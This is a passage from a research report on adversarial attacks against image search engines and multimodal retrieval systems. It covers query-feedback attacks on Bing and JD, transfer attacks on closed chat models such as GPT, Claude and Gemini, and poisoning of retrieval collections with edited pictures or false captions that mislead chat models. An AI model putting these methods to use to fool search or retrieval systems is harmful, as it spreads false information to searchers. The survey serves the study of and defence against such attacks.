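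The attack was also tested on a picture from a real rumour. In November 2020, a cropped image of an election worker in Pennsylvania spread online with a false claim of fraud. A search with that image found 160 matches on Google and 4 on TinEye, including a newspaper's correction. After the attack, Google found 11 and TinEye none. A stronger version, with a stretch of 1.3, reduced Google's matches to zero.

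Hao and colleagues suggest countering adversarial images with a browser extension that makes several copies of a picture, each slightly and randomly transformed, and searches with all of them. In a preliminary test on Google, this brought back some of the true matches.

### Learning from the engine's answers

An attacker who can search repeatedly doesn't need to know how the engine prepares a picture. Suppose the attacker tries two altered versions of the same photograph. The first has a fine texture that would strongly mislead the encoder, but the engine's resizing averages it away, and the search returns the same ten results as the unaltered photograph. The second has a smoother, weaker change that survives resizing, and only six of those ten results come back. The attacker keeps the second version and builds on it, without knowing that resizing removed the texture from the first.

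In symbols, the attacker is looking for the perturbation δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; r\Bigl(\text{results}\bigl(f(t(x+\delta))\bigr)\Bigr) \quad\text{with every } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

where $t$ is the engine's processing, $f$ is its encoder and $r$ is a score the attacker gives to the list of results. With expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker has to guess $t$. Here the engine applies the real $t$ to every trial, so a change that doesn't survive earns nothing.

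However, the feedback is coarse. The attacker sees a list of pictures without similarity scores, and a trial that moves the embedding slightly may leave the list unchanged. *QAIR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this partly by scoring each trial on how many of the original results remained and how highly they ranked, with the first result carrying about half of the total weight. The attack also used the attacker's own network to suggest promising changes, so the engine's results were needed only to correct that network's mistakes.

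In a test on Bing Visual Search, the attack succeeded on 98% of 1,000 ImageNet images. It needed 33 queries on average, with a limit of 200 per image. An attack counted as successful only if none of the original top 100 results remained in the new top 100. The perturbation budget was 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 25 on a scale of 0 to 255, well above the usual 8 or 16.

Losing all of the top 100 results is a stricter test than the one on Google. Li, Li and colleagues chose 100 because Bing may hold thousands of pictures similar to the query, but they acknowledge that an engine with many relevant pictures can replace the first hundred with others just as relevant. The 98% is therefore the share of searches whose top 100 results were all replaced, and the share that became useless to the searcher must be somewhat lower.

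QAIR's offline tests indicate how much the feedback contributes. On a collection of bird photographs, the search model ranked a picture of the right species first for 61% of unaltered queries. The best attack without feedback reduced this to 20%, and QAIR reduced it to 16%. On a collection of product photographs, QAIR succeeded 90.4% of the time, compared with 48% for a simpler version that tried random directions and counted the remaining results equally. The attacker's own network evidently accounts for much of the attack's success. *DP-TRAE* (2025) provides similar evidence, although its target was Baidu's object-recognition service, not a search engine. It misled the service on 92% of 50 images, and many of them worked before the attack had used up its queries.

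Feedback probably helps an attacker more against a live engine than it did in the offline tests, because the attacker knows less about how the live engine's software prepares the image.

An image tuned to one engine may also stop working when that engine changes. Li, Li and colleagues warn that Bing updates its system often and that some of their images may fail after a few days. An update might change the encoder, the resizing or the collection of pictures, and the attacker can't tell which. An attacker who is searching for something today can run the attack again, but an image that has to work for months needs a wider margin than the few dozen queries were meant to provide.

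### Results the attacker chose

Most of these tests only displaced the correct results, which is easier than choosing what appears instead.

In *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) partly fooled JD SnapShop, a service that finds products from a shopper's photograph. They altered the query image to change the order of five chosen products that already appeared in the results. Like QAIR, the attack uses only the list that the service returns. It scores each of the ten pairs of products as +1 if they are in the desired order and −1 if they are not, or if either product has dropped off the visible list, then averages the scores.

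Suppose the service lists the products as A, B, C, D, E and the attacker wants A, E, D, C, B.

| Products in the results | Pairs scored +1 | Pairs scored −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 4 | 6 | −0.2 |
| A, E, B, C, D | 7 | 3 | 0.4 |
| A, B, C, D (E has disappeared) | 3 | 7 | −0.4 |
| A, E, D, C, B | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Some rankings are impossible however well the perturbation survives. If the embeddings of three products lie on a straight line, no query can be furthest from the middle one, so that product can't rank last of the three. The researchers present the attacks on JD as a demonstration, with a photograph of traditional Han Chinese clothing as one example, and made their main measurements on two offline datasets. The live attack shows that someone can rearrange products near the top of a real service's results, but not that they can bring in a product that wasn't there.

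The most ambitious claim is also the most recent. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, computed patterns that make many different systems treat a picture as an example of a concept the attacker has chosen. They used one public CLIP model and never queried the systems they were attacking. For each training picture, the method compares two directions:

$$\cos\bigl(E_I(\hat{x}) - E_I(x),\; E_T(y_t) - E_T(y)\bigr)$$

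$E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $x$ is the clean picture, $\hat{x}$ is the perturbed picture after random changes of scale, rotation and position, $y$ is the true description and $y_t$ is the chosen concept. If the picture shows a dog and the chosen concept is "ship", the image embedding should move in the same direction as the text embedding when "dog" becomes "ship". The optimiser also compares "ship" with other concepts, so that the pattern favours it over all of them.

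Xu and colleagues tested the patterns on Google, Baidu, Taobao and JD, and report success rates of up to 84% on image search. That is their best result, so it may not hold for Google or for image search in general. It suggests that an attacker can steer a live engine toward a subject without feedback, if the random transformations cover enough of what the engine does. The researchers also invite readers to take a screenshot of their example, at least 256 pixels in size, and test it. A screenshot resamples the picture, so they evidently expect the pattern to survive resampling too.

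Steering a query toward ships brings up pictures of ships the engine already has. The shop wants other people's searches to bring up one particular photograph of its own. An altered query can't do that unless the photograph is in the index and already ranks well for the chosen subject.

### No live test of a planted image

Researchers do not appear to have published any test, including in 2025 and 2026, in which they put an adversarial image on the web, let a public search engine index it, and measured who found it. The closest test is the one by Zhang and colleagues on Pinecone's application, which used a gallery of 200 bird photographs and no web crawler.

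Ethics may be one reason for the lack of published tests. Hao and colleagues took care to keep their images out of the engines. They searched for every attack image after the experiment and again three months later, and found none. A researcher who planted images would interfere with other people's searches, possibly for a long time. People who plant images for profit have no reason to publish their results, so the lack of published tests isn't evidence that nobody has tried.

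The success on Bing doesn't carry over to planting images for the engine to index, because feedback is slow. If an attacker had to publish each new version of a picture and wait a week for it to be indexed, QAIR's average of 33 queries would take almost eight months, and Bing might change many times in that period. The attacker could practice with uploaded queries first, but the engine may process them differently from pictures it crawls.

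An altered image can still affect other people if they use it as a search query. Zhou and colleagues imagine a seller who puts altered product photographs on a web page, so that shoppers who search with one of them see competing products in a different order. Hao and colleagues raise a similar concern about false news pictures, which readers might try to trace with a reverse image search. In both cases the picture would first go through a website or social platform, a step the live tests don't include. The coarse changes used against image fingerprints would probably survive that step fairly well. A pattern fitted closely to Bing's processing would be less likely to survive, much as images made for Facebook failed more often than not on WeChat and QQ in the upload experiments.

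## What else must hold for a surviving image to reach searchers?

An adversarial image can survive compression and resizing and still never appear in search results. It has to fool the search engine's encoder, even though the attacker optimised it on other models. The engine also has to crawl the page, index the image without merging it with a similar one, and give its embedding enough weight in the ranking.

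### Transfer to a hidden encoder

Google and Microsoft don't publish the weights of the encoders behind their image search, so an attacker has to optimise the perturbation on open models and hope it transfers. The most recent evidence on transfer comes from commercial chat models that accept pictures, whose makers also keep the weights secret.

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 unrelated target pictures. They altered each photograph, with a budget of 16, until five open models represented it much like its target. A chat model then described the altered photograph and its target, and GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as a success. The table compares their method, IAU-FOA, with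 three earlier ones that used the same open models, budget and number of steps.

| Chat model | AnyAttack | M-Attack | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.5% | 21.9% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.4% | 30.9% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.6% | 53.5% | 72.4% | 82.2% |

Whether almost none or most of the images transfer can therefore depend on the method. IAU-FOA matches small regions of the two pictures as well as their overall embeddings. It also randomly varies brightness and colour balance during optimisation, much as expectation over transformation (EOT) does. In a smaller test with 100 pairs, leaving out those variations cut average success on six commercial models from 85.5% to 67.5%.

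The same 100 pairs show the combined effect of transfer and processing. Average success was 80.3% after JPEG compression at quality 75 and 60.5% after a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. The pictures started at only 224 by 224 pixels, so the test didn't include the large size reductions that a web photograph goes through.

Success also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* measured this on 100 pairs, using an attack that queries the target model 121 times per image.

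| Budget | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% or less |
| 16 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

In these figures, a similarity score of 0.3 counts as a success. At the 0.5 threshold Jia and colleagues used, the bottom row falls to 69%, 59% and 31%.

Success rates for the same attack on the same model can also differ widely between studies. M-Attack succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 9% of pictures in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* but for 42.5% in tests by Jia and colleagues, who applied the stricter threshold. The two studies used different sets of open models and worded the request for a description differently, and neither isolates the cause of the gap.

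None of these rates applies directly to image search, where a planted image also has to outrank other images. In the earlier hub experiments, which did measure ranking, transfer ranged from about 77% to nearly zero, depending on whether the attacker had an encoder closely related to the target. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder Google uses can't tell which case applies.

### Getting the picture into the index

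In its page on image metadata, Google advises site owners to make pages viewable without an account and not to block its crawler in robots.txt. An image that only logged-in members of a social platform can see fails the first condition, even if its perturbation survived the upload.

An image that meets the technical conditions may still not be indexed. Google says in its guide to how Search works that it can't guarantee it will crawl, index or show any content, and that it accepts no payment for doing so. According to its image guidelines, the way a page presents an image affects whether Google indexes the image. Search Engine Journal, in *Google: Unique Image Landing Pages Can Help Search Visibility*, reports advice from Google's John Mueller that an image is more likely to appear in image search if it has its own page, and that galleries may limit its visibility. The shop would therefore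 do better to give its perturbed photograph a separate page than to add it to a slideshow.

Duplicates are another obstacle. According to Lumar's second-hand notes, Google merges copies of an image that appear on several websites and links to only one page. Suppose the shop perturbs a manufacturer's stock photograph that 200 other shops also display. If Google treats all 201 files as one picture and keeps another shop's copy, it may never use the perturbed version's embedding.

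Google doesn't explain how it recognises duplicates. If it uses a perceptual hash, which a faint perturbation would hardly change, the perturbed copy would still count as a duplicate. A photograph the shop took itself would avoid this problem. But uploading the same perturbed file to many sites wouldn't help, because those copies could be merged too.

### Competing with the page's text

An indexed picture's ranking also depends on the page around it. Google writes in its image guidelines that a page's content and metadata "can have a great influence" on how and where an image appears, and calls alt text the most important attribute for describing it. Another set of notes from Lumar reports, again second-hand, that Google's image search looks mostly at alt text, the title and the text. Google's guide to its ranking systems, which covers Search in general, describes one system that matches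 concepts in queries with concepts in pages, and others that favour original content. Links and the quality of the site may also matter, but Google doesn't publish the weights it gives to any of these for images.

A simple formula shows how much the text can matter. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, describe systems that score each item by combining its picture with its text:

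$$\text{score} = \alpha\, s_{\text{picture}} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{text}}$$

Here $s_{\text{picture}}$ and $s_{\text{text}}$ are the similarities of the query to the picture and to its description, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the picture. In the earlier invented example, an attacker raised a phone-case advertisement's similarity to "dog catching a frisbee" to 0.34, just above a real photograph's 0.31. Suppose the advertisement's text has a similarity of 0.20 to the query and the photograph's caption has 0.60.

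| Weight of the picture | Perturbed advertisement | Real photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.46 |

The advertisement ranks first only if the image accounts for more than about 93% of the ranking weight. The attacker could compensate by writing about dogs and frisbees on the page, but that is ordinary keyword spam, which Google's guidelines warn against. It also makes the perturbation less necessary. Searches that start from a photograph may depend more on embeddings, since the user supplies no words to match.

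### What a thousand uploads would achieve

Suppose an attacker's method has a 10% chance of transferring to the engine's encoder at all. If it does, each picture has a 70% chance of surviving processing, a 50% chance of entering the index and a 20% chance of ranking high enough for people to see it. These numbers are invented, and each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. One picture then reaches searchers with a probability of

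$$0.10 \times 0.70 \times 0.50 \times 0.20 = 0.007$$

or 0.7%. For 1,000 different pictures, the expected number of successes is 7.

The actual result will almost never match that average. The same encoder processes all the pictures, so the method transfers either for the whole batch or for none of it. In nine cases out of ten, every picture fails. If the method does transfer, each picture has a 7% chance of success, and about 70 of them reach searchers.

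The next table gives the chance that at least one picture succeeds. The middle column assumes that each picture transfers or fails independently, and the last column assumes that the whole batch transfers or fails together.

| Pictures uploaded | Separate luck | Shared luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 10.0% |

If pictures made with the same method tend to succeed or fail together, uploading more than about 100 hardly changes the chance that any succeed. It only increases the number of successes if the method works. An attacker would gain more from trying different methods. Five methods, each with an independent 10% chance of transferring, would give a 41% chance that at least one does. The real chance would probably be lower, because attackers tend to optimise on the same few open models, which makes their methods less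 independent.

The results from chat models suggest that real transfer lies between the two columns. AnyAttack succeeded less than 1% of the time on all six commercial models, which looks like a shared failure. But M-Attack's success rates of 22% to 54% show that a method can also transfer for some pictures and not others. Repetition helps more when transfer varies more from picture to picture.

Other steps can also fail for the whole batch. If the engine crops or shrinks pictures in a way the attacker didn't expect, all 1,000 perturbations could stop working. If the pictures are all on one obscure website, the engine may rank the whole site poorly. Spreading them across sites and platforms would reduce this risk but take more work.

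### Why a small collection is an easier target

Much of this uncertainty disappears when the target is a small collection, such as a retailer's catalogue or a company's document archive. If suppliers can add pictures directly, the attacker doesn't depend on a crawler. If the operator uses an open encoder and ranks by embedding alone, the attacker can test the picture on the same model before uploading it. Suppose transfer and indexing are then certain, and the picture still has a 70% chance of surviving processing and a 60% chance of ranking high enough, because it has fewer rivals. Each upload would have a 42% chance of success, 60 times the figure for the open web.

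The attacker can also predict what people will search for. In a hospital's collection of chest X-rays, nearly every query is another chest X-ray, so Yang and colleagues could prepare their planted scans without seeing any real queries. They report that the attack also reduced the performance of retrieval systems that used SigLIP, another image-text encoder.

Curation protects against faint perturbations only if someone checks for them. An employee who approves each new picture by eye would reject an irrelevant advertisement, but would probably accept a relevant product photograph with a perturbation of 8. Software that ranks by embedding could then place that photograph above more relevant ones.

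### Editing what the picture shows

An attacker can avoid relying on subtle pixel changes to survive by changing something people can see. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vis-Poison*, targeting systems that retrieve a picture and have a chat model answer a question from it. They took a genuine photograph that answers the question and changed the relevant detail with an image editor. For example, an attacker would alter the bird's foot for the question "How many toes does a rooster have?" The rest of the photograph stays relevant, so the search still finds it.

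One model planned each edit, a second made it, and the first then checked that the new picture supported the wrong answer. This worked on a single attempt for 4,416 of 6,046 questions (73%). The researchers selected 1,260 of the successful edits and planted them among everyday photographs from MS COCO or Flickr30k. The table shows how often the planted picture ranked first in the COCO collection when the system compared image and text embeddings.

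| Encoder | 1,000 items | 10,000 items | 30,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 88.7% | 74.6% | 66.8% |
| SigLIP | 92.6% | 82.1% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 94.6% | 88.6% | 84.1% |

The researchers also tested systems that search automatically written captions instead of image embeddings. With 30,000 items in each collection, the edited picture ranked first for 57% to 88% of questions across both collections and both kinds of system. The full attack, in which the chat model also gave the wrong answer, succeeded 40.16% to 65.40% of the time. The attacker didn't know the encoder, the captioning model or the chat model.

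The success rate fell steadily as the collection grew, by roughly 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase with CLIP. If that trend continued, the rate would reach zero before the collection held a billion pictures, but the measured range is too short to extrapolate that far with any confidence. Google describes its search index as covering hundreds of billions of web pages.

Edited images also faced unusually little competition for collections of this size. The questions came from WebQA, a dataset about particular animals, buildings and objects, while COCO and Flickr30k mostly show everyday scenes. An edited photograph of a rare hummingbird would compete with few other hummingbird photographs in these collections, but on the web it would compete with the original and many others like it.

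Liang and colleagues didn't test web compression, but it is unlikely to stop most of these edits. Colour changes misled the chat models most often, 86.9% of the time once the models received the picture. A bird changed from blue to red will still be red after JPEG compression, though an extra toe might disappear in a thumbnail. Forgery-detection software flagged only 3.89% of a sample of 180 edited pictures. Checking automatically written captions for false claims and hidden instructions blocked only 22.78%, because the captions often didn't mention the altered detail.

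This attack spreads false information through pictures that belong in the results. The shop can't use it to place a shoe advertisement among dog photographs, because a visible edit large enough to do that would make the advertisement look like a dog photograph.

### Changing the words instead

The attack in *Hidden in the Metadata* replaces a picture's caption and leaves the picture unchanged, so compression and resizing can't weaken it. For each question, Edemacu and Shokri had a language model write several captions containing a false claim. They discarded any whose embedding was too far from the picture's, then chose the one closest to the question.

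The researchers added one false caption per question to the MMQA and WebQA collections. The table shows how often the system retrieved that caption when it took only the top result for MMQA and the top two for WebQA. It also shows how often the system found the correct evidence in MMQA before the attack.

| Encoder | Correct item found before, MMQA | False caption found, MMQA | False caption found, WebQA |
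|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 96.5% | 40.4% | 89.1% |
| FLAVA | 69.1% | 38.3% | 89.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 43.5% | 94.1% |
| SigLIP | 15.2% | 86.5% | 11.4% |

The highest reported success rate for the full attack, 91.6%, was against SigLIP on MMQA. But SigLIP found the correct item for only 15.2% of questions before the attack, so this result is weak evidence about a search system that works properly. CLIP's results are more informative. With CLIP, a well-chosen caption can displace a correct item in about two out of five searches, even when the system takes only one result.

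Rewording the questions barely changed how often the systems retrieved the false captions. Comparing captions with pictures didn't help much either, because the false captions matched about as well as the genuine ones.

Someone who can edit captions on a shopping site or in a photo archive may therefore have little reason to perturb pixels. On the open web, a site owner can write any alt text, but has to compete with everyone else who does the same and get past any spam defenses the engine has. Researchers tested both this attack and the visible edits on collections they had prepared themselves, so the results aren't evidence of how often anyone attempts either on a public service.

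### When the index or the encoder changes

A planted picture has to keep working after the search engine first indexes it. If the operator rebuilds the index with the same encoder and file, the picture should get nearly the same embedding. It could still lose its position if new pictures enter the collection or the operator changes how it resizes images. A fresh crawl may also fetch a different copy. Google advises large sites to use one address for an image that appears on several pages so that Google can store and reuse it. This suggests that Google doesn't download every image again each time it visits a page.

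Replacing the encoder is a more serious threat to the attack. Embeddings from different encoders aren't comparable, so the operator has to compute new ones for the whole collection. Each perturbed picture then has to work against a model that may not have existed when the attacker made the picture. If 70 planted pictures depend on the same weakness in the old encoder, one replacement could remove them all from the results.

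Tests on successive chat models give a rough idea of how long such a weakness can last. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues repeated their attack on newer versions of these models, using the same 1,000 pairs of pictures. The last column gives the minimum share of earlier successes that must also have worked on the newer model, assuming the researchers used the same altered files both times.

| Older and newer model | Success, older | Success, newer | Earlier successes that still worked |
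|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Sol | 69.6% | 61.4% | at least 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 | 82.2% | 75.6% | at least 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash, Gemini-3.7-Flash | 77.6% | 81.2% | at least 76% |

Most of these attacks evidently outlasted an update. However, the companies don't disclose whether they replaced the image encoder, so some of the newer models may still use the old one. The attack was also designed to transfer to models that weren't used to create it. A picture fitted closely to one encoder, or tuned through repeated searches on one engine, would probably fail sooner.

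Visible edits may even rank higher with a better encoder. In the COCO collection of 30,000 items, the pictures edited by Liang and colleagues ranked first for 66.8% of questions with CLIP, a 2021 model, and for 84.1% with the much newer Qwen3-VL-Embedding. When a user asks about a rooster, for example, the edited photograph shows one, so an encoder that recognises roosters more reliably is more likely to retrieve it.
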